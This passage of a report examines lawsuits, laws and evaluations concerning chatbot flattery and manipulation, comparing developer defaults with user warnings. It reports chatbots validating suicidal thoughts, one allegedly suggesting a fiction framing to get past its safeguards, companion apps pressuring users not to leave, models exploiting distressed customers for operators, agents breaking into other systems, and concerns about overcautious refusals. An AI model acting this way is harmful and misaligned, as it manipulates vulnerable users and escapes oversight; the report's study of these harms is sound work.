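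| Consumer deception | The company misled the public about the product | It advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers while knowing of serious risks |

Each legal ground gives companies a different incentive. Negligence and design claims give them a reason to make the product safer. A company can respond to a failure-to-warn claim by adding a notice, even though Ibrahim and colleagues found that notices about flattery did not make people less convinced that they were in the right. It can avoid deception claims by making the product safer or by promising less.

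American courts have traditionally restricted negligence claims for emotional harm without a physical injury. That may be one reason the best-known chatbot cases concern deaths.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the app's characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds.

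In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. She declined to hold at that stage that the app's output was protected speech, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech.

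The decision is important but narrow. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. No appeal court reviewed it, because Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

Conway's distinction between design and expression has a long history. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after using an encyclopedia to identify them. The book was a product, but the court would not apply product liability to the ideas in it.

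The distinction between design and speech is hard to apply to flattery. How much weight OpenAI gives users' ratings in training is a design decision, but the harm reaches users as words. A company sued over flattery will argue that the claim targets speech, while the claimant will argue that it targets the training that produced the speech.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the terms of use

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August in a state court in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

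In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed it at least partly on his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also told users in the terms not to treat ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth. The company added that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he used it. No verdict seems to have been reported.

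This defence puts responsibility back on the user. It assumes that a teenager in crisis can be expected to follow a contract that few adults read. The parents also allege that ChatGPT gave their son the idea for getting around its safeguards by telling him it could discuss suicide for a story. If that is true, ChatGPT helped him break the rule that OpenAI now cites against him.

Misuse is generally a strong defence in American product law only if the company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI was already testing its models on conversations about suicide before Raine died, so it would be hard to argue that this kind of use was unforeseeable. A jury could still decide that he shared responsibility, which in California can reduce the damages without ending the claim.

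OpenAI has also relied on its terms in other kinds of cases. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued that a user's consent to the terms barred all her claims about the sharing of her data.

By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, some from adults who allege that ChatGPT fed their delusions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones. California's courts have combined many of the earlier cases into one proceeding, which the group expects the new ones to join.

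### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, and its ten counts include consumer deception, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Strict liability means a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A public nuisance is conduct that endangers the whole community, so the state does not have to sue on behalf of one injured person.

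OpenAI replied that it had built protection for minors into its products, including "defaulting users whose age we are not confident into our more protective experience" (quoted in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, 2026). Common Sense Media later found that ChatGPT kept treating testers as adults after they had said they were 13. Their accounts were registered to 19-year-olds, so OpenAI might answer that it was confident of their age, though wrong. A court hearing a deception claim would have to decide how parents could reasonably understand such a promise.

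Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman has moved slowly. A federal judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026). That month, Florida also asked for an order halting ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

### The eight state suits of October 2026

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Their central manipulation claim is that OpenAI engineered users' trust and then abused it. They say the company made ChatGPT agreeable and taught it to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from telling their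 parents what they had told the chatbot.

The states cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI says the flattery in its GPT-4o update was an accident of training, and it reversed the update within days. The states would need to show that OpenAI wanted the engagement that flattery brings, or that it knew of the risk and advertised ChatGPT as safe anyway. The false advertising would be easier to prove, and it fits the laws the states chose to sue under.

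The states rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead the public. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also allege a public nuisance. Arkansas and Montana accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting children's data.

All the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that Arkansas wants a fine of $10,000 for each violation, doubled if the person harmed was elderly or disabled. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. It could count an advertisement once, or once for each person it misled, in which case 10,000 misled people would bring the basic penalty to $100 million.

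Some of the remedies have little to do with psychological harm. The states cite incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and they want to stop the company from developing self-improving models until it can show that those models will act in line with human values. California's suit in November also concerned those agents.

OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It wants states to make rules for the entire AI industry, not just one company. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are the subject of the suits.

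Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may predate the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is any safer. Better protections would not excuse earlier deception, but they could weaken the case for further changes to the product.

None of the eight suits seems to have produced a ruling yet. Texas filed a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman later in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. British Columbia had sued the company in September over a school shooting, and 42 states led by New York are investigating it.

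### The verdicts and settlement against Meta

The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties on Meta that year for telling the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million. The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms.

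Also in August, Meta agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion that resolved claims by nearly every state, ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and committed the company to stronger child-safety measures. A settlement can change a product sooner than years of appeals would, though it doesn't establish that the allegations were true.

These outcomes show that juries will hold a technology company liable for deception or for negligent design. It is less certain how the OpenAI cases will end. Only eight states joined the October action, compared with 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, and that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app. The states may have a stronger response on speech than they had against Meta, because Meta mostly distributes what other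 people write, whereas OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's answers.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software as a product. Its explanatory recitals mention AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. Under the directive, a manufacturer owes compensation for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. Member states must apply these rules from 9 December 2026.

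The directive also counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury. The recitals describe this as certified damage that affects a person's general health and could require treatment. If a doctor attributes a user's psychosis to months of conversations with a chatbot, the user could therefore bring a claim without a physical injury. The woman who regretted her message could not, and neither could someone who was manipulated into a bad decision but did not become ill.

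A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Under the recitals, this includes some misuse, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children, and warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, so OpenAI could not defeat a claim just by pointing to its terms of use. A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

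Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses to disclose it, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

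Courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They might greatly help a family that could never reconstruct how a model was trained, but the family would still need evidence that the chatbot probably contributed to the illness.

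According to its recitals, the directive also does not cover information, such as the content of an e-book or a media file, because information is not a product. This limit could matter more for chatbots than for any other software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old directive when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product. The newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. A claimant would reply that the defect is the software's tendency to flatter or to reinforce delusions, not the content of a particular answer. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

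If an operator builds a family-advice app on a developer's model, an injured user can claim against the operator and, if the model was defective, against the developer as a component maker. But the new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December. An older chatbot remains covered by the 1985 directive unless its maker changes it substantially, for instance through an update. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so someone harmed by a model that a hobbyist altered and put online may have nobody to sue.

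### Companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which it defines roughly as AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Since January 2026, companies have had to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and to maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images.

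People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so they can bring a claim even if their losses are hard to value. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but not whether those users got help.

The law does little about manipulation itself. An earlier draft would have required companies to stop chatbots from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, as slot machines do, but legislators removed the requirement. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires regular reminders that a companion chatbot is not human. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

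### Proposals for a duty of care

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, without specifying which features they must build. Negligence law already imposes this duty in many situations, but courts can disagree about whether it covers a chatbot's conversations. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court over careless design and missing warnings. It would also prohibit contract terms that waive users' rights. Supporters favour a general duty because companies can comply with a specific rule, such as a reminder every three hours, while leaving the rest of a manipulative product unchanged.

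Free speech is the first obstacle to holding companies liable for psychological harm. A company required to protect users' mental health must decide which lawful conversations might harm it, and in practice the government would be pressuring the company to suppress them. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld part of an injunction against a California law on children's online safety because the law required companies to assess and reduce children's exposure to potentially harmful material. A duty to avoid specific features, such as guilt-tripping users who try to leave, would be easier to defend than a general duty to prevent distress.

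Critics also expect liability to make products overcautious. A company that can be sued for a harmful answer but not for an unhelpful refusal has a reason to refuse too often, and a grieving user who wants to talk late at night may get only a hotline number. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had a related concern when he vetoed a stricter bill on children's companion chatbots in October 2025, warning that it could amount to a total ban for minors. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s while families were suing it, which suggests that the concern is realistic, but without evidence on how those teenagers fared, it is unclear whether the company was overcautious.

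Proving cause may be the hardest problem. Suppose a flattering model raises the number of breakdowns from 20 to 30 per million users. It has caused ten of the 30, so the chance that it caused any particular one is a third. In general, if the product multiplies the risk by *R*, that chance is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*.

American civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the breakdown. If the only evidence is statistical, the breakdown rate among users must be more than double the rate among comparable people who don't use the chatbot. The company could then have to pay for every breakdown among its users, including those that would have happened anyway, but it would pay for none if the ratio were below two. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this ratio for any chatbot.

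Courts do have evidence beyond such averages, because a chatbot case often includes a complete record of the conversations. The record can show that an assistant discouraged a user from calling a friend, though not whether the user would have called otherwise. State attorneys general can avoid much of this difficulty in a deception case, because they generally have to prove that a company misled the public, not that its product caused a particular person's illness.

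## Where the comparison with cybersecurity holds and where it fails

Nobody has yet measured how much harm the lawsuits or several other attempts to protect users prevent. Researchers and companies that did measure results measured different things, such as clicks on test emails and changes of opinion.

| Case | Who had to act | People reached or studied | Outcome measured | Effect | Strength of the design |
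|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing lessons in San Diego | Employees | 19,789 | Clicks on test emails | About an eighth fewer | Strong: random assignment |
| Google's automatic two-step login | Google | Over 150 million | Hacked accounts | 50% fewer | Weak: unpublished company analysis |
| Microsoft's security defaults | Microsoft | 30 million organisations | Compromises | 80% fewer | Weak: compares unlike customers |
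| Macro blocking | Microsoft | Office users, number unknown | Email campaigns with macros | 66% fewer | Weak: count ended before the main rollout |
| CISA's pledge | Manufacturers | Customers of about 300 companies | Features shipped | No figure for compromises | None |
| General warning about AI persuasion | Users | 3,208 | Change in political opinions | 48% smaller | Strong: random assignment, but no later follow-up |
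| Warning about flattery | Users | 2,610 | Belief in being right, willingness to make amends | None detected | Strong: random assignment |
| Reversal of the flattering GPT-4o | OpenAI | Probably hundreds of millions | None published | Unknown | None |
| Retraining for users in distress | OpenAI | Over 800 million a week | Undesired answers | 65% to 80% fewer | Weak: company's own tests |
| ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI | Teenagers, number unknown | Support offered in replies to 201 prompts | Mixed | Weak: before and after |
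| Lawsuits over chatbots | AI companies, under pressure from courts | Users of the products | None yet | Unknown | None |

All the studies in the table with strong designs tested user-side measures, although the measures that reached millions of people came from developers. Researchers can show a warning to a random half of their volunteers without a developer's help, but only Google can turn on two-step login for a random half of its users. The studies therefore show fairly precisely how little phishing lessons achieve, but give only a vague idea of how much defaults achieve.

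Google's reported 50% reduction may be partly due to enrolled accounts having more careful owners, since 9to5Google quotes the company as comparing them with "those not enrolled". Still, the true reduction would have to be only a quarter of the reported one to be as small as San Diego's.

In security, then, defaults look much better than training. The AI cases are less clear, because the largest well-measured effect comes from a warning.

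### A formula for the harm prevented

A rough way to put such different measures on one scale is to multiply four numbers:

share of harm prevented = reach × uptake × effect × (1 − displacement).

Reach is the share of at-risk people whose product includes the measure. Uptake is the share of those people who heed it or leave it on, and effect is how much it reduces harm among them. Displacement is the share of the prevented harm that occurs in another way instead.

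The table below compares a warning that halves the harm, roughly the effect Orchinik and Rand found on changes in political opinion, with a default that has a weaker effect on each person.

| Measure | Reach | Uptake | Effect | Displacement | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that a fifth of users heed | 100% (invented) | 20% (invented) | 50% | 0% (invented) | 10% |
| Protection that is on by default | 100% (invented) | 90% | 30% (invented) | 20% (invented) | 22% |
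| The same protection as an opt-in | 100% (invented) | 1.8% | 30% (invented) | 20% (invented) | 0.4% |

The invented figure of one fifth is close to the 24% of phishing lessons that employees finished in the trial by Ho and colleagues. The other two uptake figures are based on two-step login at Microsoft. 1.8% of business users had it when they had to opt in, while more than 80% of new customers and 94% of existing ones kept it when it was on by default. The 94% may be too high for AI. Weinert explained that Microsoft would start with organisations that were a good fit, so it had picked customers who were unlikely to object.

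On these numbers, the default prevents about twice as much harm as the warning. The estimate most likely to reverse that ranking is the share of users who heed the warning. If it were just over 43%, the warning would prevent more harm than the default. The same would happen if the default's effect were below 14% or its displacement above 63%.

A fifth may well be too low, because Orchinik and Rand's result is already an average over everyone who was shown the warning, including people who skimmed or ignored it. Multiplying that average by the share who heed the warning counts the skimmers twice. Uptake here should mean the share of people who see the warning, which a developer could bring close to 100% by showing it before every conversation. The warning would then prevent about half the harm, and the default would need an effect of 69% to match it.

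That probably overestimates the warning's effect. Volunteers in a paid study are more likely to read a notice than people opening an app for the hundredth time. The experiments also mostly measured opinions, while harm often depends on what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of AI persuasion that adapts to people's bodily signals, cites earlier research in which disclosure changed how people judged AI content more readily than what they chose or shared. The warnings about flattery had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were, so a default that reduced that harm even modestly would do better, even if everyone read the warning.

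The formula also assumes that all users are equally at risk. Suppose the 10% of users who switch the default off suffer 40% of the harm, a figure invented for illustration. The default would then cover only 60% of the harm and prevent 14% of the total instead of 22%. That is still slightly more than the warning prevents when a fifth of users heed it.

Displacement is the hardest input to estimate. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it happens. When crime moved elsewhere, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction the project achieved. A later printing of the review (Guerette and Bowers, 2017) found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. That figure measures how often some crime moved, not how much, so it can't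 go straight into the formula.

Criminals may also find it easier to switch methods online than on the street. More than half of the 15 groups that Proofpoint tracked using disk images began using them after January 2022, around the time Microsoft announced that it would block macros.

### Herley's defence of users who ignore advice

People who ignore protective advice aren't necessarily lazy. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that rejecting security advice is usually rational. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, pointed out that everyone pays for advice in time and effort, while it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If advice lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, and each victim loses *H*, following it is worthwhile only if

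yearly cost < Δ*p* × *H*.

His clearest example is checking web addresses for signs of phishing. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and supposed that each victim spent ten hours recovering. The average user would then lose about 2.2 minutes a year to phishing (0.0037 × 600 minutes). Someone who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much.

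Even advice that removed the risk entirely would justify only about 0.36 seconds of a user's time a day. Herley gives that limit for advice that halves the risk, but halving it would justify only 0.18 seconds. He also put direct phishing losses at only 33 cents per American user a year, and banks mostly covered them.

Herley criticized security experts for reasoning from the worst case, which most users never experience. He wanted them to give less advice and aim it at the people most at risk. Later evidence on targeted teaching is discouraging. The San Diego lessons went only to people who had just clicked on a phishing link, and most of them barely looked at the lessons. Ho and colleagues also describe a study in which employees who had failed at least five simulations in two years had to take an intensive course. These employees kept failing more often than their coworkers, though they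 might have done even worse without the course.

A similar calculation for AI warnings is less discouraging. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 does real harm, and a warning takes 20 seconds to read and halves the risk. The rate is invented, but Sharma and colleagues found a serious risk of distorted beliefs in slightly fewer than one conversation in 1,000. People would spend about 11 hours reading the warning 2,000 times to prevent one harm. That is time well spent if the harm is a lasting break with a brother, but not if it is a slightly different opinion on zoning. Showing the warning only to people who ask for personal advice would reduce the reading time, but the warnings about flattery failed in those conversations.

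Part of Herley's argument doesn't apply to AI. Banks can refund stolen money, but nobody can restore a lost friendship that way. Herley also trusted users to judge the average harm better than experts. Fraud victims usually find out that money is missing, but someone whom an assistant has flattered out of apologising may never find out what harm that did. If users ignore warnings about AI, that is therefore weaker evidence than in cybersecurity that the warnings aren't worth their time.

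Defaults also take up users' time. In Microsoft's data from 2022, attackers got into about 1% of business accounts without two-step login over several months. If each break-in took the user ten hours to resolve, preventing nearly all of them would save the average user about six minutes, enough for 36 extra login steps of ten seconds each. The ten hours and ten seconds are assumptions, and a hacked business account can do an employer far more harm than the loss of ten hours. Still, these estimates make Microsoft's practice of asking most users for a second step mainly on new devices seem easier to justify than asking at every login.

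### A product that manipulates its own users

A hacker is an outsider whom both the software company and its customers want to stop. But a chatbot can itself manipulate users, and its maker may profit from the manipulation. Most of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied earn money from advertising, subscriptions or add-ons, so their makers gain when people stay longer.

Their study found that the apps often answer a goodbye with emotional pressure, and it also explains why a goodbye is a tempting time to apply it. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of the real conversations in three datasets included a farewell. The share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half for some of the longest ones. The most engaged users are therefore the most likely to tell an app they are leaving, and the most exposed to pressure to stay. Futurism reports that the manipulative replies kept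 people in the chat five times as long, on average, as neutral ones.

General-purpose assistants raise similar concerns. 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots* describes a Center for Democracy & Technology study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and companion apps. The researchers listed 37 "dark patterns", or deceptive designs, that chatbots could use.

This difference from hacking favours making developers responsible for preventing manipulation. A software company has to defend its product against criminals it doesn't control, whereas a developer can stop its own chatbot from making users feel guilty for leaving. Of the six companion apps, only Flourish used no manipulative farewells, and it was also the only one that sold no premium add-ons. One app is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the tactics come from the business model and not from the technology.

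Those who prefer to rely on users can reply that the same incentives make developers poor guardians. Microsoft wanted its login protection to work, but a company that earns more from attached users has a reason to make its protections weak. It can also set defaults that work against users, such as the pre-ticked boxes that appear on some lists of dark patterns. This is a good reason not to trust voluntary defaults without outside checks, but a weaker reason to rely on users' vigilance, because the company can test its tactics on millions of people while each user faces them alone.

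### Persuasion without a clear boundary

An attacker either got into an account or didn't, even if the owner never finds out, but manipulation has no such clear boundary. Cheng and colleagues point out that personal questions have no agreed right answer, so neither a user nor a developer can check a single reply against one. A model can even flatter people by contradicting them. If the woman had written that she thought she had treated her brother badly, an assistant that told her she had done nothing wrong would have disagreed with her while telling her what she hoped to hear.

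A developer that blocks too much will also block honest persuasion, which favours relying on users' own judgement. *Just the Facts* (2026) investigates why people believe less in a conspiracy theory after a model argues against it with reasons and evidence. A rule against changing users' minds would prevent those conversations and leave the false belief in place.

Developers can, however, measure how often a model flatters people across thousands of conversations without having to classify every reply. Cheng and colleagues gave models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deceiving people and harming a relationship. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. People can disagree about many individual cases and still agree that the rate is too high.

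Users who try to protect themselves face the same difficulty, because they still have to decide which arguments to accept. Orchinik and Rand caution that their warning may work differently on beliefs about matters of fact, such as conspiracy theories, than on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

### What users lose when a developer blocks something

Blocking a malicious macro takes nothing useful from an office, and an office that loses a harmless one can usually find another way to automate a spreadsheet. Warmth is harder to replace, and for many people it is the reason to use a companion app. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI companions relieved loneliness by making people feel heard.

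These losses are a reason to let users decide how much protection they want. Those who think developers should be responsible can reply that companies often overestimate how much people will mind compulsory protections. Many teams at Microsoft expected customers to hate compulsory two-step login for consumer accounts, but retention improved by more than 5%.

Less flattery could also benefit users. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the flattering model was less likely than the candid one to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. A candid assistant might have given the woman a little less comfort but some idea of how the quarrel looked to her brother.

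Reducing flattery differs from requiring two-step login because customers who find the login annoying still don't want to be hacked, whereas many people want flattery and trust a model more when it flatters them. A developer that reduces flattery may therefore lose customers even if the change leaves them better off, so customer retention is a poor way to judge the change.

### Models outside a developer's control

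Microsoft controls the login page for all its consumer accounts, so in March 2025 it could introduce a new one for more than a billion users and make passkeys the default wherever possible. No AI developer has that kind of control over the models people can use. OpenAI can make ChatGPT less flattering, but it can't change a rival's companion app or a model that someone has downloaded and altered. The models Cheng and colleagues tested included six that anyone can download, from Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek, so flattery isn't confined to products that one company runs.

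This favours teaching users, who can apply what they learn to any model. But the advantage applies to skills that people remember, not to warnings inside an app, because people using another product won't see a warning in ChatGPT. The best result for a user-side measure came from a text that people read just before talking to a model, and there is much less evidence for lasting skills.

The developer's side can also reply that partial coverage is still worth having. Suppose a fifth of the harm came from models the default didn't cover (this figure is also invented). The default in the worked example would then prevent 17% of all harm instead of 22%. A warning shown to all users and heeded by a fifth of them would do better only if the default covered models responsible for less than 46% of the harm.

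### Power over users' beliefs

Blocking a macro gives Microsoft no influence over what its customers think about marriage or money, but a developer that trains a model to push back on users has to decide when to challenge them. Cheng and colleagues compared models' responses with human advice from popular Reddit answers and professional columnists. They acknowledge that this advice probably reflects American norms, and they used it to measure how common flattery was, without proposing it as an ideal. A developer that trained a model to match it could spread American views about family obligations to users around the world.

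Developers try to align models with what people want, but Staddon and Oprea worry that using the models may change what people want. This is one reason they argue for helping users to engage critically with models. They also note that existing methods for detecting invented facts weren't designed for non-experts, and that protective rules sometimes make models refuse harmless questions.

This is the strongest point in favour of users' own judgement. The reply is that developers can't avoid influencing beliefs. A model they train to win approval also shapes what people think, by making them surer of what they already believed. Developers who leave a model's flattery uncorrected are also making a choice, and users have even less chance to object to that choice if nobody has written it down.

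Developers can limit their own power by making rules about how a model influences people rather than what people should conclude. They don't have to take sides in anyone's private life to bar a model from pressuring users to stay in a conversation, or to require it to ask about the other person's side of a quarrel before giving a verdict. The woman could hear that question and still decide that her brother was in the wrong.

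## What evidence would settle the question

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how much influence a company should have over its users' beliefs, and no experiment can settle that. They also disagree about how many people each kind of protection would spare from harm. Researchers could test this, but they would have to measure harm to people rather than improvements in model answers or quiz scores.

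### Which harms to count

A trial needs an outcome that is common enough to study and that researchers can count reliably, and few of the candidate outcomes meet both requirements.

| Outcome | How often it occurs | How reliably researchers can count it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs | Often, when a model sets out to persuade | Well, by asking before and after, but honest persuasion changes beliefs too |
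| Regretted decisions | Visible in about 0.018% of Claude conversations, an undercount | Poorly from transcripts, better from later surveys |
| Money lost | No known rate for AI assistants | Well from payment records, but the cause of a loss is often unclear |
| Dependence | Possible signs in about 0.15% of ChatGPT users a week | Moderately, from questionnaires and hours of use |
| Crisis contacts | Rarely, with no known rate for chatbot users | Well from health records, but more contacts can mean more people got help |

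The figure for regretted decisions comes from Sharma and colleagues, who looked for signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret over sending a message Claude drafted. Most people who regret a message probably never go back to tell the assistant, so a survey would catch more of them. Three months later, researchers could ask the woman who quarrelled with her brother whether she would send the message again and whether the two of them are speaking.

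Counting regret would still miss people who never realise that an assistant misled them. In 0.048% of the Claude conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and most of them expressed no regret. A trial therefore also needs to measure outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion of the assistant, such as lost friendships, debts or hospital admissions.

Researchers should name one main outcome in advance, whatever they choose to count. If they tested five independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, they would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵) even if there were no real effects, and a company could then publicise whichever result it liked.

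### What current tests measure

Automated tests are the cheapest way to gather evidence. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models would exploit a customer's weakness on an operator's behalf. In one scenario, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the operator told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the models followed such goals, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the operator's choice in at most 2.1% of replies.

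Two other models labelled all 619,600 replies, and two people checked 300 of them. When the two people agreed, the models' shared label matched theirs 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the test identifies exploitative replies, but no customer took a voucher, so the test doesn't show how much money people would lose.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) cover far more kinds of behaviour, using 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, mostly about wellbeing, learning and relationships. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. On the four measures that experts reviewed together, the automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, but pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time. The expert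 review covered 18 of the 809 measures.

Simulated users protect real people from harm during testing, which is why *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over several turns, used a model to play the user. *AI Psychosis* (2026) based its simulated users on people's Reddit posts because it had no real chatbot conversations from the same people. But a simulated user can't lose money or a friend, so these tests can only be checked against human opinions of the text.

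Google DeepMind's experiments come closer to measuring harm. After participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues let them sign a petition, donate or invest part of a bonus, or spend it on a food supplement. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and decisions about equally, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

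The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't test one subject in one country and assume the result holds elsewhere. The funds, supplements and charities were invented, because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. These studies therefore measure a model's influence by small decisions people make within minutes, and honest arguments may have caused some of those decisions.

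### Long conversations and real transcripts

Psychological harm often builds up over weeks. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues point out that harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges. The Psychosis-bench test uses 12 turns, and OpenAI's 2025 test on suicide and self-harm used 40. Morrin and colleagues also warn that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. They want researchers to ask users how certain they feel and how strongly they want to keep chatting, and to find out how they sleep that night.

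*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to chatbots. Newer models then wrote the next reply at each point. Longer histories made some behaviour worse. When the models could see 350 more earlier messages, the rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The automated judge matched human coders about 78% of the time.

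Progress on this test can easily look larger than it is. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, showed delusion-related behaviour in 86.2% of replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, it did so in only 50.3%, because they had deliberately picked conversations that went badly. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%, which is much better than GPT-4o's 50.3%, but about half of its apparent improvement over the original transcripts probably comes from that selection. The test also keeps the users' original messages, so it can't show whether a better reply would have changed what they did next.

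Anthropic's analysis covers ordinary use, so it is the best of these methods for estimating how common a problem is. When Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one severity level. But they saw only single conversations, so they couldn't follow users across chats or in the rest of their lives. They recommend interviews, records that span several sessions, and randomised trials.

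### Trials that last for weeks

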